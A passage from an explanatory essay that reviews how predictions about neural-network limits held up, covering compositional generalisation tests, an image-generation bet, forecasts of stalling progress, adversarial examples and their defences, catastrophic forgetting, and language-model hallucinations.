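The sceptics' case is weakest on what should replace the test. Kocijan and colleagues suggest free-form questions about long documents, or new tasks that a person explains in words. People now give chatbots such work every day, and much of it goes well. Kocijan and colleagues also concede that Elazar's analysis covered only models with special training for the task, and not the later ones that succeed without it. The complaint about narrow training applies much less to those later models, though the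 one about leaks applies more, since the test sentences have been on the web for over a decade. The Winograd test is a clear case of a benchmark that fell quickly, but nobody can date the fall of the obstacle it represented, because its designers never agreed on a better measure of common sense.

### Recombining known parts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of system to explain thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because people build both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules. Researchers call this ability systematic compositionality. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that networks learn associations, and that learning associations does not guarantee that a network that understands the first sentence will also understand the second.

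For thirty years researchers tested the claim without settling it. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) lists some of the attempts. In 1998 networks often failed on new pairs of familiar items, while in 2007 and 2009 other networks behaved systematically in small language tasks. Because the networks and tests differed, researchers could infer little about one network from results on another.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) gave the dispute a common test, called SCAN, in which a network must translate simple commands into actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. A vocabulary of 13 words and six actions yields 20,910 commands, each with one right answer. Lake and Baroni tested 180 variants of the recurrent networks that then dominated machine translation, and varied which commands the networks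 saw in training.

| Split | Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, plus every command without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, plus every command without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

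On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right, so the networks were not simply memorising. But a network that had learned "run", "run twice" and "jump" almost always failed on "jump twice".

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" hints at the cause. A network in the "turn left" experiment still often produces left turns, for commands such as "walk left", so it learns how that action combines with others. In the "jump" experiment, it produces a jump only for the bare command. Lake and Baroni found that the network represented "run" and "look" as similar (0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction), but the nearest command to "jump" scored only 0.15, so the network did not treat "jump" as the same sort of word.

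When training included eight combined "jump" commands, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the networks could learn the pattern, but they needed dozens of examples where a person would need none. In a small translation experiment, a network trained on a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" correctly translated only one of eight similar sentences (such as "you are daxy").

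Other researchers soon challenged the result. *Jump to better conclusions* argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake and Baroni, with João Loula, tried a different split that required a network to combine known words in a new way, as in "jump around right". Recurrent networks still failed to extract the rules. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better, but their mistakes followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules either. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a large improvement from a network that handles the order of words separately from their meanings.

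In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples that broke long commands into shorter ones, and had it solve the short ones first. The model scored at least 99% on every SCAN split, including the length split, where it scored only 16% when it reasoned step by step without breaking commands down. However, the method depends on people showing the model how to break down a command, and the model had trained on public code that may have included SCAN.

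In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might "learn to learn", and they followed this up in a 2023 *Nature* paper. They trained a small network on a long series of tiny invented languages. In each language, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations, so memorising any one language didn't help. The trained network matched people's performance on tasks of this kind and had an error rate under 1% on SCAN's "jump" split, but it still failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that a standard network can be as systematic as people if it is trained to be.

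The delay was therefore five or six years counting from SCAN, or about 35 counting from Fodor and Pylyshyn. Both starting dates are defensible. The 1988 paper described the obstacle but gave no test that a network could clearly pass or fail, and the recurrent networks that could turn one sequence into another became common only around 2014. Still, Lake and Baroni presented SCAN as a new test in an old debate. Counting from 2017 measures only how long the test stood, and leaves out 29 years in which researchers were trying to remove the obstacle.

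Even a perfect score does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's deeper argument. They accepted that someone might build a network that handled both sentences about John and Mary. But they objected that someone could just as easily build one that handled only the first, so networks do not explain why no human mind handles only one. The 2023 network is systematic because its designers trained it to be, so a philosopher who sides with Fodor can accept the result and still object. The objection is then about explaining the human mind, and is no longer a prediction about what networks will be unable to do.

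### Alexander's bet on pictures

Image generators of 2022 had a similar weakness. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that the systems fundamentally lacked an internal model of the world, and that solving these problems was "AI-complete", or as hard as building a full human-like intelligence.

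They bet $100 on it in June 2022, on terms Alexander gives in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The bet used five prompts, including the astronaut, a stained-glass picture of a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder, and a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen would settle any dispute.

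Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won, based on images from Google's Imagen. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had a team review the images. The team judged that Imagen had succeeded on one prompt, while Alexander had counted three. They faulted the basketball, for example, for being more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim, and the bet continued.

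| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Branwen agreed that he had won |

The grading was partly subjective. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong forum post, judged Imagen 3 successful on four prompts, while Alexander judged it successful on three. The final images were hard to dispute, because ChatGPT produced all five scenes at the first attempt. Others were also too optimistic about the date. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters answering *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance at 90%, but no model won the bet that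 year.

Vitor was wrong that the task required a full human-like intelligence, unless ChatGPT in 2025 already counts as one. Alexander correctly predicted the outcome, but it took two and a half or three years rather than a few months. Surge AI summarised his argument as a prediction that bigger, but not fundamentally different, models would fix most such errors, and the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI describes DALL-E as a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. The design of 4o is substantially different, since it generates images piece by piece with the same network that handles language. But Imagen 3 still used diffusion, and by Alexander's count it had already reached the winning score six months earlier.

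Marcus, who was not a party to the bet, responded the next day. *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* grants that Alexander had strong grounds for his claim on the specifics, but disputes that five prompts show a decades-old problem to be solved. Alexander himself had supplied some evidence for Marcus's doubt. When he asked 4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, it made mistakes, which he attributed to something like the limits of human working memory.

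Later models can handle more complex scenes. A picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, posted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), shows a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car in pursuit. The model also added a road sign that nobody had asked for. The picture has more relations between objects than any of the five prompts in the bet, though a single picture proves little about reliability.

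### Forecasts that progress was ending

Some sceptics predicted more broadly that progress in deep learning as a whole was running out. In December 2017 François Chollet, then at Google, wrote that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, including vision and speech. A few weeks later, in *Deep Learning*, the paper that listed ten limits of the method, Marcus wrote that the field "may well be approaching a wall" and noted that he had expected this in 2012.

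Chollet's claim was narrow and partly fair. By 2017 the best networks in the ImageNet contest made errors on only about 2% of photographs, which left little room for improvement on that benchmark. His examples did not include language, and within a year of his remark OpenAI and Google had published the first GPT and BERT.

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, gave a more testable reason in December 2019. He told *Wired* that the cost of the biggest experiments was rising tenfold a year. He said one experiment might already cost seven figures but nobody could afford nine or ten, so the field would eventually hit a wall. In April 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is nine figures. *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter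 of 2026. That figure covers everything the company runs rather than a single experiment, but it still shows that Pesenti misjudged what investors would pay.

Marcus returned to the theme in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus. He opened with Hinton's failed, optimistic forecast from 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, which had led Hinton to advise that hospitals stop training them. Marcus suggested that scaling might already be reaching diminishing returns and called for hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic rules. GPT-4 came out a year later. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities. That claim is weaker than the one in the title, is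 compatible with years of rapid progress, and is still open.

The last group of warnings came from inside the industry. In November 2024, *The Information*, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that new models at the leading companies were improving less than their builders had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

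### What came after pre-training

By then OpenAI had already released the first products of another approach. Its o1 models, which appeared in September 2024, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their training used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, for example by running a program through a set of tests. A simple version works like this:

1. Give the pre-trained model a problem and have it write several complete attempts.
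2. Run a checker on each attempt and set its reward r to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Work out the average reward r̄ for that problem.
4. Change the weights in proportion to (r − r̄) × ∇ log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that attempt and ∇ log p is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. Steps of reasoning that tend to lead to right answers become more common, even though nobody has marked them individually. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which pre-training provides.

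The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe of this kind in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult American school mathematics contest during reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek built its main release, R1, on the same pre-trained network as V3, a chatbot released the month before, so the two can be roughly compared. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, each with a margin of a few points. Before reasoning models, the best score had been rising by about 6 points a year.

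Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The trend starts with OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6. GPT-5 reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Extending the trend to mid-November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch AI gave the new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, at the top of that range. Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the index a week earlier, so the score may not be exactly comparable with the trend, but there is no sign of a slowdown.

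It is less certain how far the gains extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration on three of four measures, all three weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where checkers are easy to write. It found none on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five tries and no outside tools. Longer answers and reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time, so the data don't show how much each contributed. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, put the turning point in April 2024, five months before o1. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried the two leading models on its index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and neither met the standard it expects of employees.

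### Right about the recipe, wrong about the field?

Defenders of the sceptics can reply that the forecasts were about pre-training larger and larger networks, that this did stop producing progress, and that the field advanced only by changing its method. The best evidence for this comes from ARC, a benchmark of small visual puzzles that people find easy, which Chollet published in 2019. On these puzzles, pre-training larger models did stall and a new method worked. By Chollet's account, language models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and a different kind of system. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on the third version of the benchmark.

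Across many benchmarks, though, the old recipe did not stall when predicted. On Epoch AI's index, the best score among models without the new kind of reasoning rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 137.6 in February 2025. The February 2025 model was GPT-4.5, whose disappointing progress had prompted some of the November 2024 reports, and it scored about two points above the trend for its type. It may well have been a poor return on the money, which is a fair way to read the reports. But scores for the old recipe, which both Marcus and Pesenti had been talking about, were still rising three years after Marcus's essay and five years after Pesenti's interview.

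The reply fits the reports of late 2024 fairly well, Chollet's puzzles very well, and the forecasts of 2019 and 2022 badly. It also weakens the sceptics' case, because a limit on one method helps predict the field's progress only if nobody is likely to find another method soon. In 2024, OpenAI was already selling a product that used another method two months before newspapers reported the problem.

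The new recipe also has a predicted limit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs indicated in early 2025 that they could keep increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning at the then-current rate for only one or two years, until early 2027 at the latest, before they ran short of hardware.

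## Which obstacles have lasted ten years or more?

Some obstacles have outlasted many announced solutions. In 1989 two psychologists showed that a neural network can lose what it has learned as soon as it starts learning something else. In 2013 researchers at Google showed that changes too small to see can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Networks that write text also state falsehoods fluently, which is probably the best-known complaint about chatbots. Researchers had described this problem by 2017, just short of a decade ago.

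An old obstacle may no longer matter much, either because researchers have reduced it until it rarely causes trouble or because users have found a way around it. A workaround is less reliable than a solution because it can stop working when people use networks in a new way.

### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could change a network's answer at will by adding an imperceptible pattern to a photograph. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". These often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different number of layers or different training photographs, so the fault was not limited to one badly trained network.

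Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was simple addition. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a unit's weighted sum of n pixel values, and may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise the value by ε wherever the weight is positive and lower it by ε wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the total the same way, and the total grows by

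ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, ε is 0.007 and the average weight is 0.01, the total moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, although no value changes by more than 0.7% of its range. Random changes of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.03, because they mostly cancel out and their combined effect grows with the square root of n.

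A deep network has no single list of weights to consult, but backpropagation can calculate the slope of the error with respect to each pixel as well as each weight. The attack moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the error:

new x = x + ε × sign(∂E/∂x).

This one step made a leading network of the time label a picture of a panda as a "gibbon" when ε was 0.007. With a larger ε, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong on a benchmark of handwritten digits.

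The arithmetic explains why tiny changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully explain adversarial examples, because it assumes that the network behaves like a single weighted sum near each photograph. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an ordinary picture and its altered version usually fall in regions where the network follows different weighted sums. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Also in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on altered pictures, labelled with the wrong answers that the alterations had produced. The network then classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. This suggests that the faint patterns carry real information about the categories, which networks use and people do not notice.

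### What happened to the defences

Goodfellow and his co-authors also tried a remedy, adversarial training, which adds pictures altered by an attack to the training data with their correct labels. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Other researchers then proposed many other defences, but most failed when someone attacked them properly.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a major conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network, except two with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine hid the slopes that an attacker needs but left the network's underlying mistakes in place. One popular approach, for example, cleaned up each picture before the network saw it,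 using a step such as rounding. The slope of such a step is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that relies on slopes has nothing to follow.

But the cleaned picture still looks almost the same as the original, so when calculating backward, Athalye and his co-authors treated the cleaning step as if it did nothing. The resulting slopes were accurate enough. If a defence altered pictures at random, they averaged the slopes over many random alterations. Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, and the seventh failed partly. The other two of the nine used adversarial training. The stronger one, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, still classified 47% of pictures correctly. These results came out before the conference took place.

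After this episode, researchers began to test their defences against attacks designed for them, but this did not help enough. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, all of which had been tested this way. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate. The 2018 result is better evidence because it covers nearly all the defences of one kind at one conference.

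As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs to find only one way through a defence, so a defender must show that there is none. A new defence therefore looks strongest when its designers first publish it. Someone counting announcements in early 2018 would have concluded that several groups had just solved the problem.

### How robust the best classifiers are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are benchmarks of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and by at most 4/255 on ImageNet.

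| Benchmark | Most robust network, under attack | Same network, ordinary photographs | Best ordinary network, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training has improved a good deal since Madry's 47%, but it makes networks less accurate on unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network misclassifies 6.4% of these photographs, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. The 98 networks in this comparison are on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

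Progress may also have slowed. The newest network in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first on CIFAR-10, but that network also dates from 2024.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and measured how accuracy under attack grew with computing power. Their best network reached 74%. From the trend, they estimated that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is close to a billion times what their best network used, and would occupy 25,000 top-end chips for about 3,000 years.

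They also gave the attacked pictures to people, who got only about 90% right. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but it gives a better target than a perfect score. The best networks are about 25 points below a perfect score but only about 15 below people.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Position* that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They add that the field has since turned to attacks on language models, which are harder to define, prevent and measure.

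It seems fairest to say that researchers have reduced the obstacle but not removed it, so a count of durations should list it as an open case of at least 13 years. Most of the image classifiers that companies use never face an attacker, but that was just as true in 2013, so it is not a sign of progress. Companies can also protect a system without a robust network, for instance by controlling who may submit pictures or having a person check important decisions, but these measures leave the network as easy to fool as before.

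### Learning one thing and forgetting another

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They used backpropagation to train a small network on the 17 sums involving one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums involving two. The network learned these easily, but after one round of this training it could no longer answer the first set properly. It even got worse for a while at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

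They also repeated a 1959 memory experiment with a neural network. In the original, people learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same words differently. At the end, people could still recall about half of the first list, while the network had lost all of it.

A network with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is enough to show the cause. The old task is to output 0 when both inputs are 1, and the new task is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. If both weights start at 0, the network already does the old task. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, because x₂ is 0. The network then outputs 1 on the old task instead of 0. Weights of 1 and −1 would handle both tasks, and training on a mixture of the tasks would produce them.

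In the oldest remedy, called replay or rehearsal, the trainer keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. DeepMind's game-playing networks of the 2010s used a form of it, storing recent moments of play and training on a random selection. Replay works well, but it requires storage for the old data and computing power to train on it again.

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method that needs no old data, elastic weight consolidation. After the network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters for A. While the network learns task B, a penalty then discourages changes to the important weights:

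L = L_B + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the value that weight i had after task A, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance to A as the average squared slope of the log of the network's predicted probability with respect to that weight. It is large if small changes to the weight alter the network's answers to A. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have F values of 10 and 0.1. Moving the first by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.0125, so learning B will mostly change the unimportant weights.

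DeepMind's network learned several Atari games in turn using elastic weight consolidation, though not as well as separate networks trained on one game each. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias tested the method more strictly. Their networks learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time, then had to identify any digit without being told which pair it came from. Elastic weight consolidation scored about 20%, the score of a network that remembers only the last two digits. A form of replay that trained on generated imitations of earlier digits scored around 90%.

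Meanwhile, most of the field avoided the problem. The standard way to train a network is to shuffle all the data together, so that there is no earlier task to forget. Companies pre-train language models this way, and to add knowledge later, they train a new model or continue training on a mixture of old and new text. They then release the model to users with its weights fixed.

### Learning on the job

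This workaround is harder to rely on now that people want models that keep learning while in use. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model a set of new facts through ordinary training, and its score on an older set of general questions fell by 89%. They also tried giving the model a large bank of memory slots and updating only the few used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. With this method the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

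Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples written by others. They think this is because a model practising on its own attempts stays close to its previous behaviour. In January 2026, Shenfeld and others built on this by showing a model a worked example, then training it to respond the same way without the example. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. These results are encouraging, but a handful of skills or a batch of facts is much less than an employee learns in six months.

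Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. That puts his deadline at early 2028, so his forecast is still open. His larger point was that models can do most of what they need to without it. Pre-training gives them far broader knowledge than any person has. They can also learn from their context, the text available to them while they work, without any change to their weights. He compared a context of a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading. In programming, a model can read all of a company's code at the start of a task, which might take a new employee months to understand.

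Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory of the job. His test was a video editor, who over months learns his taste and his audience's. He rated language models about seven out of ten at choosing clips from a transcript, and said he had no lasting way to teach them to do better. He also thought that six months of such experience might need a context of 10 or 100 million tokens, and that users already reported worse results with very long contexts. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem. He guessed that an AI would match an editor with six months' experience in one to three years, with roughly even odds.

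Catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989, still happens 37 years later when a plain network is trained on one task and then another. For most of that time it limited ordinary work very little, because shuffling the data was an easy workaround. Longer contexts and written notes may turn out to be enough for a job like the editor's. Otherwise, forgetting will have become one of the main limits on what AI can do.

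### Confident falsehoods

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces complaints about hallucinations, or fluent but false text, back to a 2017 study of networks that turned tables of data into prose. Hallucinations became a public issue after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and some prominent people soon predicted that the problem would go away.

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, wrote that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The same month, Sam Altman told an audience in India that the problem would be much improved within a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer talk about it. That summer the linguist Emily Bender told the Associated Press that the problem was not fixable.

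Suleyman's prediction was wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, and the smaller o4-mini to 48%, up from 16% for the older o1. Altman was half right, because factual errors later became much less frequent but people have not stopped talking about them. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its models with web search on, using questions typical of what people ask ChatGPT. When GPT-5 reasoned first, 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for o3 and about 21% for GPT-4o.

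### Why models make things up

In 2023, Yann LeCun argued that the longer a language model's answer is, the more likely it is to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This formula assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. With e at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign. But reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, often detect errors along the way, and are usually more accurate as a result.

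In September 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blamed models' false answers on the way people train and test them. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. The researchers argued that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

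"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The usual scoring counts only correct answers, so it can miss large differences in error rates. On a set of hard factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini was right 24% of the time and a small version of the newer GPT-5 was right 22% of the time, so o4-mini looked slightly better. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on 75% of them, while the GPT-5 model declined about half and was wrong on 26% of all the questions.

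This account covers facts that a model doesn't know. Hu and colleagues looked at errors that models make even though they have the relevant facts. One of their examples is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because text about short distances usually does, although the car has to come along. In their theory, a familiar association beats the correct line of thought when it was much more common in the training text:

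P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (frequency of shortcut / frequency of correct path) × (confidence in shortcut / confidence in correct path)

The proof depends on the strong assumption that the rest of the question doesn't affect how much the model favors one candidate over the other. This is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive clue, so the theory describes the error better than it predicts when a model will make it.

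Their experiments are more convincing. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one added fact, which ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of models from four companies. Models that chose wrongly often answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately. On 500 everyday choices like the car wash, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions were designed to trick the models, which had no access to web search, so ordinary users would see different error rates.

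### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reliably answer questions that people find easy. In one question, models see a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

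The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

Random errors alone could explain most of the drop from 97% to 86%, since a model that is wrong 3% of the time at random gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The exam also can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because its questions were chosen to expose failures. The team began with failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and the failure looked absurd. Still, the result matters for anyone who wants to leave a model unattended, since a job with many easy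 steps can fail at any of them.

Inconsistency doesn't explain every failure. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best of eight models scored only 65.6% even with three tries at each question.

"Reduced", then, describes the problem of false statements best, though how much depends on the work. Workarounds are strong where something outside the model can catch its mistakes. Kelly and colleagues mention Levent Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, so a model can make many mistakes on the way to such a proof without doing harm. Web search gives weaker protection, because a model can misread a page. A lawyer or doctor who asks about an unusual case often has no automatic check and must verify the answer by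 hand.

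## Did researchers predict the methods that worked?

On the whole, leading researchers have been fairly good at predicting what neural networks would learn to do and much worse at predicting how. In 2006 Hinton was right that deep networks deserved another try, but within a few years researchers had dropped the layer-by-layer pre-training he proposed for them. Not knowing which method will work makes it hard to predict when a problem will be solved.

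### Five forecasts from 2015

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) ended their *Nature* review of deep learning with a short section of five predictions about the field's future. Scoring all five avoids picking only the ones that came true.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term. | Pre-training on unlabelled text became the first stage of building large language models. | Right |
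| Much of the progress in vision would come from convolutional networks joined to recurrent networks that use reinforcement learning to decide where to look. | Networks that process the whole picture at once led the field. | Wrong about the method |
| Deep learning would have a large impact on language understanding over the next few years. | It took over machine translation and then most other language tasks. | Right |
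| Recurrent networks would understand text much better once they learned to attend to one part at a time. | They did, but attention then replaced the recurrent networks. | Half right about the method |
| Major progress would ultimately come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. | Reasoning models brought large gains from 2024. | Right about the goal, arguable on the method |

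Unsupervised learning means learning from data that nobody has labelled. The prediction was bold in 2015 because, as LeCun and colleagues acknowledged, the success of training on labelled data had overshadowed unsupervised learning. They reasoned that people and animals discover how the world works mostly by watching it. They cited eight papers on methods such as autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input. None of the papers was about language, but the prediction came true there, through networks that guess the next word or a missing word. Earlier in the review, they had described such a network and noted that it learned similar vectors (lists of numbers) for Tuesday and Wednesday, but they didn't connect it with their prediction. Some people would dispute that guessing words is unsupervised, since every guess has a right answer, although the text itself supplies that answer.

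The vision forecast was much more specific. People see sharply only in the middle of their visual field, so they move their eyes to whatever matters. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) describes a network that similarly processes one part of an image at a time, using what it has processed so far to select the next part. LeCun and colleagues cited Ba (2015), which describes a successor to this system and notes that nobody had shown the original working on real-world images, only on cluttered digits and a toy control problem.

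Before the end of 2015, Microsoft's residual network had won the ImageNet contest without choosing where to look in an image. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton called residual networks the most popular family of networks for vision. The forecast that vision systems would learn where to look through reinforcement learning may still deserve some credit. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning, can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it works on a question. But o3 came ten years after the forecast, and most of the progress in between came from other methods.

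Attention succeeded first in language, in a softer form. In the version that became standard, the network compares a vector q, which represents what it is looking for, with a vector kᵢ for each word of the text. It turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of another set of vectors, vᵢ:

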